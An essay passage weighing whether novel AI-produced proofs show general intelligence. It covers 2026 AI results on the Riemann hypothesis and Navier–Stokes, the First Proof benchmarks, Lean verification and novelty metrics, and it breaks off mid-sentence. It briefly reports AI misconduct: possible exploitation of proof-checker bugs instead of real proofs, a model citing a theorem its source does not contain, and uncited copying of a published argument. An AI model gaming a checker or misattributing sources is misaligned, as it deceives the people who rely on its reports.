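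Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Even a bound of 100% would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every nontrivial zero lies on the line, because 100% of infinitely many zeros can still leave exceptions.

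Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each worked on part of the task. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

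The proof combined earlier human work in a way nobody had before. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but they assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Later mathematicians found ways to use the techniques without that assumption, and Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. In the resulting paper, Claude attributes the constant 0.6725 to 1975 work by Montgomery and Taylor that assumed the hypothesis. The advance was to reach the same constant without the assumption.

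People can follow this proof. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, independently rederived the result and wrote a short explanation for experts. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, specialists from outside the company, examined the paper. Another Anthropic employee worked with Claude on a Lean version, which passed the standard validation tool. In this case, the model made almost all the mathematical choices, while people set the target, kept the work going and did part of the checking.

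### The Navier–Stokes equations

One of the million-dollar Millennium problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations must stay smooth. The alternative, called blow-up, is that its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time. A solution may address either a fluid with no outside force or one stirred by a smooth outside force.

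On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that blow-up can happen with such a force. About ten thousand software agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026). If all of them ran the whole time, that comes to about a hundred years of work by one agent. The written proof is 166 pages, and the Lean version has 616,000 lines. Alexander Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, knew of nobody who had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages.

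How much people contributed is hard to measure. According to Gamburd, the machine assembled its strategy from a programme that people had developed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-up solutions for simpler equations by hand. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who spoke to OpenAI before the release, said he had learned that a whole team was involved and had first given the model easier problems. Someone at OpenAI therefore made strategic choices, even if the agents found the details.

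Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, according to Torres's (2026) summary of their paper in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, since the Lean proof can establish it by a different argument, but it means that Lean has not checked the argument in the 166-page written proof.

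Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on the same programme for a year, with help from several language models. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction, again with a smooth outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the method in a post on Mastodon (Tao, 2026). It builds a solution in stages by adding small, localised, rapidly varying waves to the existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each new wave exponentially, so that it dominates before the next stage begins.

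Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks rewriting the machine's arguments, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao over the phone. They also checked the result in Lean, so the two September proofs are about equally secure, but only the Euler proof was understood by anyone when it came out.

On 20 November they went further and proved blow-up without any outside force. For the Euler equations, they and Matei Coiculescu wrote a human-readable paper. Their Navier–Stokes proof is rougher, but its strategy is clear. It uses a computer to construct an approximate solution that repeats its own shape on smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies close by. Tao describes both in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which lists that day's three results in order of how well people understood them,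 with the Riemann proof last.

### OpenAI's October release

In his August essay, Gowers doubted that language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He argued that if they were, they would have produced far more results, given their speed. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. The release removes this reason for doubt, but a model could produce that many results and still be worse than people at some kinds of mathematics.

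OpenAI used an unreleased internal model. The company said that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, as Slashdot reports in *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, collected the other main figures:

| Feature of the release | Figure |
|---|---|
| Major open problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
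| Problems with a full or partial result | 372 |
| Full solutions, as a share of the 372 | 63% |
| Solutions of special cases only | 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Results that are counterexamples | 21% |
| Average working time per result | about 3 hours |
| Rough cost per result | $100 to $1,000 |

The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, roughly 6% of those it attempted. This is an extraordinary number for open problems, but the model would probably have failed on a problem chosen at random from the list. The cost was too low for the sort of effort that OpenAI had put into Navier–Stokes.

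The best-known result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about a kind of colouring puzzle. Each object must get one of a fixed set of colours, and rules link some pairs of objects, so that the colour of one object in a linked pair determines the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find by colouring one object and following the consequences. The conjecture concerns puzzles where a few rules have to be broken. According to the conjecture, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which not even 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in a huge class for which nobody has found a fast general method.

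The conjecture matters because it settles how well computers can approximate solutions to many other problems. Suppose you want to split people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A known method always gets at least about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The proof came with a Lean version.

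Other proofs used techniques that mathematicians recognised. Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two unrelated problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Although humans devised the trick, the model seems to have found how to apply it to those problems.

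It is hard to say more exactly who did what, because the release included prompts for only ten of the proofs and named "OpenAI" as the author of every article, which is very unusual in mathematics. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that this kept the company's own mathematicians anonymous. But if the company's description is right, nobody guided the model during most of the proofs, so the main human contribution was choosing the problems.

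By November the release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version. Lean code in a paper does not always mean that a computer has checked the main result. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard estimated that for about 38 of 290 theorems the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more.

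Most of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. Presentation was part of the problem, since one reader asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one, as theHigherGeometer mentions in another post.

### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. These functions give finer information about the primes, such as how evenly they are spread among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

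Levent Alpöge had worked with an internal version of Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November. The timeline begins with an argument in OpenAI's October release, so the proof drew on mathematics produced by another company's AI as well as on human work.

The starting point was an older proof of a similar hypothesis, in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov counted certain points by constructing a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for 10 of them, there are at most 100 points. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit. Multiplicity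 has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because finding it usually involves calculus, and it isn't clear what it would mean to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge wrote that he first had them combine two ideas, one of which was already new, in a simplified setting, and then guided the work to the corresponding case for the actual hypothesis. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is the replacement for multiplicity. The proof uses a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift replaces one repeat. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which is 1,000 lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this line alone would astonish other mathematicians. He also admitted that he had little mastery of some of the theory needed for the later steps.

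This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. But he had hoped to work on the problem himself since he was a student, which gave him a reason to claim more of the credit than he did. His account suggests that he chose the direction and Claude supplied much of the technical mathematics, including some of the important ideas.

It is less clear what Claude could have done without Alpöge. An earlier attempt in August, with encouragement from a non-mathematician, produced the result on zeros but no proof of the hypothesis. This is some reason to think Alpöge's guidance mattered, but the later model may also have been better, and OpenAI's October argument was not yet available in August. The Riemann proof is the more impressive result, but the October results are clearer evidence of what a model can do on its own, because they typically came from one prompt.

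### The four checks

Alpöge published only Lean code, about 17 million lines, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, too many for any referee to read. The next day the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which follow questions Buzzard had set out eight days before the release.

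1. *The statement is right.* Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully. Alpöge did not have to write his own.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people built the whole library on their own machines without errors, and all obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. *The code proves that statement.* A file can contain a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" after changing the meaning of a word in it, so that the theorem becomes trivial. Volunteers therefore put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
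4. *The proof is valid.* Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw steps. They worked from an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original contained something designed to interfere with the checking.

The fourth check mattered because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. In 2026 there was a short spike in bugs found in proof checkers, including the one at the core of Lean, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he had never seen an agent try this unasked, but he thought the danger called for a checker that was itself proved correct. His program, con-leche, was ready just in time. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent.

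Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check that also covered the generalized hypothesis. A Lean file can introduce extra axioms, so someone could fake a proof by assuming the result. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results behind the theorems and found no errors.

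Together these checks make the proof more certain than most published mathematics, where one or two referees may have read the argument. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page attempt at the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

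### Whether anyone can follow the Riemann proof

Nobody yet understands the whole Riemann proof as mathematicians normally understand a proof. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a set of connections between number theory and other fields. A person looking at one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to get through the original code.

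Most of the length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Reading it at a line a second would take 21 hours. They also made a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the 76,000-line version through six checkers, and all of them accepted it.

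Explaining the argument in ordinary mathematical language is taking longer. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. So far it derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which the guide fully proves, and refers to the Lean code for some of what is missing. (Some mathematicians complain that proofs like this bring no understanding, but that is a different complaint from saying that they might be wrong.)

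### How many famous problems have fallen

Companies choose which results to announce, so a list of announcements can exaggerate what AI can do. djbinder's count avoids some of this bias because it starts with a list of open problems in mathematics, ranked by how often papers mention them, and records which have been resolved and when. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

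Mentions measure how much mathematicians talk about a problem, and a problem may be famous because it is easy to state. The count also includes proofs by people who had a lot of help from AI, such as Alpöge's, so it doesn't show what models can do alone. But neither point explains why problems that mathematicians had mostly failed to solve for decades were suddenly being solved at more than sixty times the earlier rate.

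djbinder also examined the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. To disprove a general claim, one only needs a single case where it fails, and a machine can try a great many cases. The Erdős result fits this description. Gowers had already remarked in August that models could find proofs of difficult statements as well. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade.

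That difference is too small to show that AI is worse than people at counterexamples. If there were 60 AI results, for instance, the human rate would predict 15 counterexamples, and getting 12 could easily happen by chance. But if the suspicion were right, the AI share should be well above the human share, and it isn't. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in the October release, although the two sets of problems probably overlap.

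## When a proof counts as absent from the training data

Some proofs are correct and almost certainly in no training set, but nobody would take them as a sign of intelligence. For example, a correct statement of the product of two random twenty-digit numbers is a theorem, and a simple program can write a formal proof of it. There are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible pairs of such numbers, so even a model trained on a hundred trillion worked multiplications would almost certainly not have seen that one.

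New theorems are generally easy to produce. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example in which you take a set of true statements, join every pair with "and", then do the same to the results. Each round roughly squares the number of theorems, so ten statements become about 10³² after five rounds. The proof criterion therefore needs a stronger sense of "new" than absence from the training data.

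### Six senses of novelty

A proof can be new in at least six senses, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

1. *New text.* Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying together any finite list of them and adding one. The result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. Anyone who explains this in fresh words has written a proof that no training set contains word for word.
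2. *New theorem.* The twenty-digit product is an example. The statement is new, but the method of proving it is centuries old.
3. *New route to a known theorem.* In 1730 Christian Goldbach proved Euclid's theorem another way. In the sequence 3, 5, 17, 257, …, each number is two more than the product of all the earlier ones (3 × 5 × 17 + 2 = 257). Any factor that two of them shared would have to divide 2, but they are all odd. Each number therefore has a prime factor that none of the others has, and the sequence never ends.
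4. *New combination of known lemmas.* Among any 51 different whole numbers from 1 to 100, one divides another. The proof combines two familiar facts. Every whole number is an odd number times a power of two, and 51 objects can't go into 50 boxes without two sharing a box. There are only 50 odd numbers up to 100, so two of the chosen numbers have the same odd part, and the smaller divides the larger.
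5. *New method.* In 1947 Paul Erdős used randomness to prove that certain arrangements exist. For example, toss a coin for each pair among 1,024 people to decide whether they know each other. On average there will be less than a trillionth of a group of 20 who all know each other or are all strangers, so some arrangement must have no such group. Mathematicians have used the method on a great many other problems since.
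6. *New concept.* Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about three-dimensional shapes. But Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, point out that William Thurston first had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics for them.

The list isn't in strict order, since a new concept may come with no proof at all, but results further down it are usually harder to explain by what their author had already read. The Riemann proof certainly goes beyond the second sense. Its chain of theta lifts, which Claude suggested as a replacement for multiplicity, looks like a new method, though it is too early to say whether it will work on other problems.

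A model can also use material that was never in its training data, by searching the web or reading a paper that a user gives it. For instance, Claude didn't have to invent the OpenAI argument that the Riemann proof started from, whether or not that argument was in its training data.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Erdős. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A problem listed as "open" was only one that Bloom didn't know a solution to (The Decoder).

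In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes a post in which Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Bloom hadn't known about those papers. Weil deleted his post.

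*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives a first-hand account of the work under the heading "Literature search". The researchers ran queries on many problems in parallel and used GPT-5 to filter the responses. They never saw it falsely claim to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. It could not have found older papers by searching for the problem numbers, because Bloom's numbering dates from 2024. A person usually has to guess the right search phrase or follow long chains of references, but with GPT-5 the researchers could just enter the problem statement.

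This ability is useful, and recognising a problem under another field's terminology takes some mathematical competence, but it is different from finding a proof. In this episode GPT-5 supplied the references, and the people describing its work made the mistake. By February 2026 AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature searches of this kind.

The mistake is harder to catch when a model writes out an existing proof without citing it. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, mentions a proof from the start-up Axiom Math that turned out to be a misrepresented search result. A failed search for earlier proofs can't rule this out, since the old proof may use different words or be in a field nobody checked. The risk is greatest for obscure results, such as a lemma in a forgotten 1970s paper.

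### First Proof, February 2026

Eleven mathematicians tried to rule out retrieval in advance by setting questions whose answers they had found but not yet put online. They published ten such questions on 5 February 2026 under the name First Proof. The questions came from fields as far apart as symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. Many were lemmas, small steps towards a larger result, and not important enough to publish alone.

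Anyone could try the questions on any AI system for about a week, until the answers were decrypted. The systems could search the web, but people were not supposed to supply mathematical ideas. Abouzaid and colleagues set no formal grading scheme, because a question can have several correct proofs and an expert has to read each one. Before choosing the ten, they tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI and excluded any for which this revealed an existing answer. The companies therefore held the questions for a while (up to 30 days at OpenAI), but not the authors' answers.

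The organisers then tested Gemini 3 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They judged only the best answers to Questions 9 and 10 correct, and both questions turned out to have close precedents:

- Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published in 2024. The model found the same algebraic relations as he had, but proved that they worked by a different argument.
- Question 10 asked for a faster way to solve a large system of equations. The model's method was more efficient than that of the question's author, Tamara Kolda, and used an insight she had missed. She then searched for it and found the main idea in an earlier paper.

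Question 1 also had relevant material online, because its author, Martin Hairer, had once posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage. ChatGPT cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof and failed to fill the gaps. So even experts who set out to find questions without published answers missed relevant material for three of the ten.

AI companies got better results than the organisers did in their own tests. OpenAI spent a week on the questions with its newest internal models and "expert feedback" from mathematicians. Its chief scientist thought that six of its ten answers were probably correct, but Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that others had already found possible holes in at least one. Because of the feedback, it is hard to tell how much of the work the models did themselves.

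Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia is a clearer case because it received no human hints. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, 2026) reports that most experts judged the agent's answers to Questions 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 correct. According to InfoQ (2026), five of seven experts accepted the answer to Question 8, and Aletheia returned no solution to the four remaining questions. However, at least three of the six questions it solved had close precedents. These were Questions 9 and 10, and Question 5, whose human proof follows the outline of an earlier paper.

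A proof checker such as Lean could not easily have replaced the experts. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a project to translate some of the answers into Lean. The researchers chose only Questions 4 and 6, partly because five of the others needed mathematics that Lean's main library didn't yet contain.

### First Proof, June 2026

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and had referees grade the answers. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

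1. Mathematicians contributed unpublished problems with solutions of at most eight pages. They also recorded in advance what was novel about each solution and how hard it had been to find.
2. The contributors tried the problems on several public models, under agreements that the provider would keep no data. The organisers dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the ten that remained.
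3. Each competing system received the problems once, on a computer that the organisers controlled, and had 24 hours to answer without human help. It could use only models available to the public.
4. Thirty expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Two or three referees read each answer, and it passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

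The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine or check the results.

| System | Main model | Answers passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
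| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

Together they passed seven of the ten problems. Technical failures left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6 and corrupted parts of Momus's run, so the ranking isn't very reliable. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself passed four of the nine problems that ProofCouncil answered, two fewer than ProofCouncil. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost roughly $350 a problem, against $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

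The passes vary widely in novelty. Problem 2 is about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had recently proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he replaced smooth paper with triangles that can stretch in certain ways, so that his theorem would not apply directly. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof would solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might take years.

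Three systems passed Problem 2, all by adapting Schwartz's published argument. ProofCouncil's answer followed it line by line in places and used his labels *B*, *T*, *D* and *H*, but didn't cite him. A journal would probably have rejected it for that. But the second half of the answer had a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. The literature included neither the theorem nor the finished proof, but it already included much of the difficult thinking.

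Problem 5 is better evidence of originality. The problem is to determine whether a certain randomly disturbed system can have more than one stable long-run pattern of behaviour. The usual methods fail because the equation contains an infinitely sharp spike. The three human authors had needed four to five weeks. ProofCouncil found a different proof that the pattern is unique and established a somewhat stronger result along the way. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Its main tool was a known lemma applied in a new way, so the proof is a new route and a new combination but probably not a new method.

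Problem 3 concerns weighted coin tosses, where each coin lands heads with probability *p* and the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The problem's human authors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had noticed a link to an old conjecture about sums of numbers, and used a known partial result on it to settle every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil reduced the problem to a special case of the same conjecture but did not identify it as such. It still passed because it had proved the inequality for other values of *p*, including a family that seemed to be new.

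In Problem 7, by contrast, the question supplied the new concept. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors had defined a new kind of space and asked whether it could always be shrunk to a point. They had spent two or three hours trying to prove something similar before they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems also found counterexamples, which shows that they could work with a definition they had never seen, but not that they could have thought of it.

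No system passed Problem 4, which is about mappings between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who wrote the problem. The theorem was essentially the problem itself, and Guth's paper contains no such theorem. A reader can therefore mistake an invented result for a retrieved one, or the reverse.

The organisers published all the solutions in June, so the batch can no longer serve as a clean test. In October, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reported that a system called Ansatz had passed all ten problems by the study's own grading, counting one partial result as a pass. This result came after the solutions were public.

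### Attempts to calculate novelty

Expert referees are slow and expensive, so several researchers have tried to calculate novelty instead. Barkeshli and colleagues start from the idea that a theorem is new if it isn't easily provable from what is already known. They measure the cost of a proof, *c*, by adding up the lengths of all the statements in it. The complexity of a theorem, *m*, is the cost of its cheapest proof. They then define the theorem's efficiency, one possible sign of its importance, as

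*E* = *m* ÷ *l*

where *l* is the length of the theorem's own statement. If a statement of 20 symbols has a cheapest proof of 10,000 symbols, *E* is 500. If someone then adds a lemma to the library that cuts the proof to 200 symbols, *E* falls to 10. Novelty in this sense depends on what is in the library at the time.

The measure correctly rules out theorems made by joining known ones with "and", because each takes only one more step. But it can give long, routine work the same credit as insight. For example, a statement of the trillionth decimal digit of π is very short and every known proof of it is extremely long, yet a standard program can compute the digit. The measure is also hard to apply, because any known proof gives only an upper limit on *m*, which a later proof may lower. Barkeshli and colleagues leave testing such measures on real proofs to others.

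Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, measures something narrower, which is how unusual a proof's ingredients are for the kind of theorem it proves. The program takes a Lean proof and lists the families of earlier results that it uses. It then finds the 32 most similar theorem statements in an older version of Mathlib, Lean's main library. From those and from wider patterns in the library, it estimates the probability *q* that a proof of such a theorem would use each family *f*. The score is

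*S* = Σ *w* × (−log *q*(*f*))

where *w* is the weight of each family in the proof. Suppose a proof uses two families, each with a weight of 1. If both had a probability of 0.2, the score is about 3.2. If one had a probability of only 0.01, it is about 6.2.

To test the score, Somani showed topologists pairs of proofs and asked which one took the less standard route. PriorProof agreed with the majority of three raters on 53 of 76 pairs, or 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Somani had excluded a fourth rater after seeing the responses. The best language-model judge agreed on 60 pairs, though the difference between it and PriorProof could be chance. So the score measures something real, but not very reliably. Somani also says that it misses novelty in definitions and unexpected connections between familiar families. These make up much of the fourth and sixth senses of novelty, and people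 most often dispute the fourth when they say that AI only recombines what it has read.

Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, ask how easily a machine could recover each step of a proof if someone removed it. They give each step a recoverability score, *α*, which is the lower of two figures. One shows how far an automated prover can shorten the step by rebuilding it from the library and the earlier steps. The other shows how closely the step resembles existing material in some area of Mathlib. The score for the whole proof is

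*PP* = exp(Σ *w* × (−log *α*) ÷ Σ *w*)

where *w* is the size of the step. With their settings, *α* can't fall below 1/501, so the score runs from 1, if every step is fully recoverable, to 501.

They applied it to Claude's August 2026 proof about the zeros of the zeta function, which scored 388. Of its 2,399 steps, 2,032 counted as highly surprising. One was an inequality that Anthropic's own report had identified as the new idea, which is encouraging. But another was an inequality that John von Neumann proved in 1937, which got the highest possible surprise score because nobody had yet added it to Mathlib. Das and Banerjee therefore say that the result shows what a machine can't recover from Mathlib, not how many new ideas the proof contains.

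The weighting is a more serious problem. One step, about differentiating an integral, has a size of nearly 65 million, while the inequality that Anthropic singled out has a size of 150. The inequality could therefore be completely routine or completely original without visibly changing the total. A score of 388 is also hard to interpret without knowing the scores of ordinary human proofs.

Both programs compare a proof with Mathlib, which is far smaller than the mathematical literature and is not what the models were trained on. A proof can therefore score high even if the whole argument appeared in a journal article that the model was trained on.

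### Models trained only on old texts

Another approach is to restrict the training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. This Einstein test resembles Mappouras's single-discipline test but targets a particular discovery.

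A model with a training cutoff at the end of 1913 could start much closer to general relativity than one with a cutoff in 1905. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that gravity bends light. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of the full theory.

Telling a modern model to forget what came after a certain date isn't enough. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that later knowledge leaked into the answers, and that the amount depended on the wording. Models did better when told to use only information from before a date than when told to imagine it was that date, although both instructions set the same limit. Researchers therefore have to train a new model from scratch to exclude later knowledge.

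Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it on English texts from 1700 to 1913, mostly books from Harvard's library. Later information can get into such a model in several ways:

- Libraries add modern stamps, catalogue entries and notes to old books. Another historical model learned to write "Digitized by Google".
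- The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can carry information if its makers built it from later writing. *SciTBERT* (2026) warns that such a tokenizer gives more compact codes to terms that became common only later. If "spacetime" had its own token, for example, the model would have a hint that the word was going to matter.
- Developers usually train a model to follow instructions by using examples from modern people or modern AI. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from the words of old documents, but they had Claude write the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked.

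Luo and colleagues looked for leaks by measuring how probable models rated descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat. This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly worked, but an average can hide individual leaks. Talkie, a larger model with a cutoff in 1930, could name the US president of 1936. Franklin Roosevelt first won the presidency in 1932, so the model must have got this from later material. A leak that small would not matter for most purposes, but a single paragraph on curved spacetime could invalidate an Einstein test.

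These models are also much weaker than current ones. Luo and colleagues had about 54 billion tokens of old text, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, nearly 300 times as many. On a set of easy science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right and a smaller modern model, Qwen3-4B, got 77%. Some of the difference may come from the questions' modern wording and subject matter. Even so, if a model like TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, the most likely explanation would be that the model was weak, not that machines can't make such discoveries.

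A success would need careful checking too, because an examiner who knows the answer can give it away by asking whether gravity might be a kind of geometry, or by picking the one promising reply out of ten thousand. The second problem would be easier to avoid in mathematics, where an examiner could give a model trained only on older text the bare statement of a later theorem and let a proof checker judge the attempts. But the statement may depend on concepts that mathematicians invented after the cutoff, and supplying those would give away part of the discovery.

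Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, propose studying concepts directly by building several artificial communities, letting each develop mathematics under different conditions, and comparing the results. If communities that had never encountered the idea of a mathematical group, for instance, kept inventing it, that would be good evidence that machines can originate concepts. The researchers would first have to build models that could do mathematics without learning it from human texts, or at least without learning it from texts that mention groups.

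## How strongly a novel proof supports a claim of general intelligence

Copying can't explain a proof that is new in one of the stronger senses. But to infer from such a proof that the machine behind it has general intelligence, one still needs several more assumptions. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The proof was absent from the machine's training data.
2. The machine produced the proof, and its users did not.
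3. Producing the proof took reasoning.
4. Reasoning of that kind is general, so a machine that can do it can also reason about other things.
5. So the machine is generally intelligent.

In its summary of the criterion, Mind Matters covers the first two premises by excluding breakthroughs that can be traced to earlier text or human help. It doesn't argue separately for the third and fourth, perhaps because there is little reason to question them when a person wrote the proof.

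### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

In 1996 EQP, a program that nobody would call generally intelligent, proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States wrote the program to derive equations from other equations. It didn't learn, so it had no training data.

The conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write *x* + *y* for "*x* or *y*" and *n*(*x*) for "not *x*". McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, recounts that in 1933 E. V. Huntington derived the whole of Boolean algebra from three laws. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

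*n*(*n*(*x*) + *y*) + *n*(*n*(*x*) + *n*(*y*)) = *x*

Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third law:

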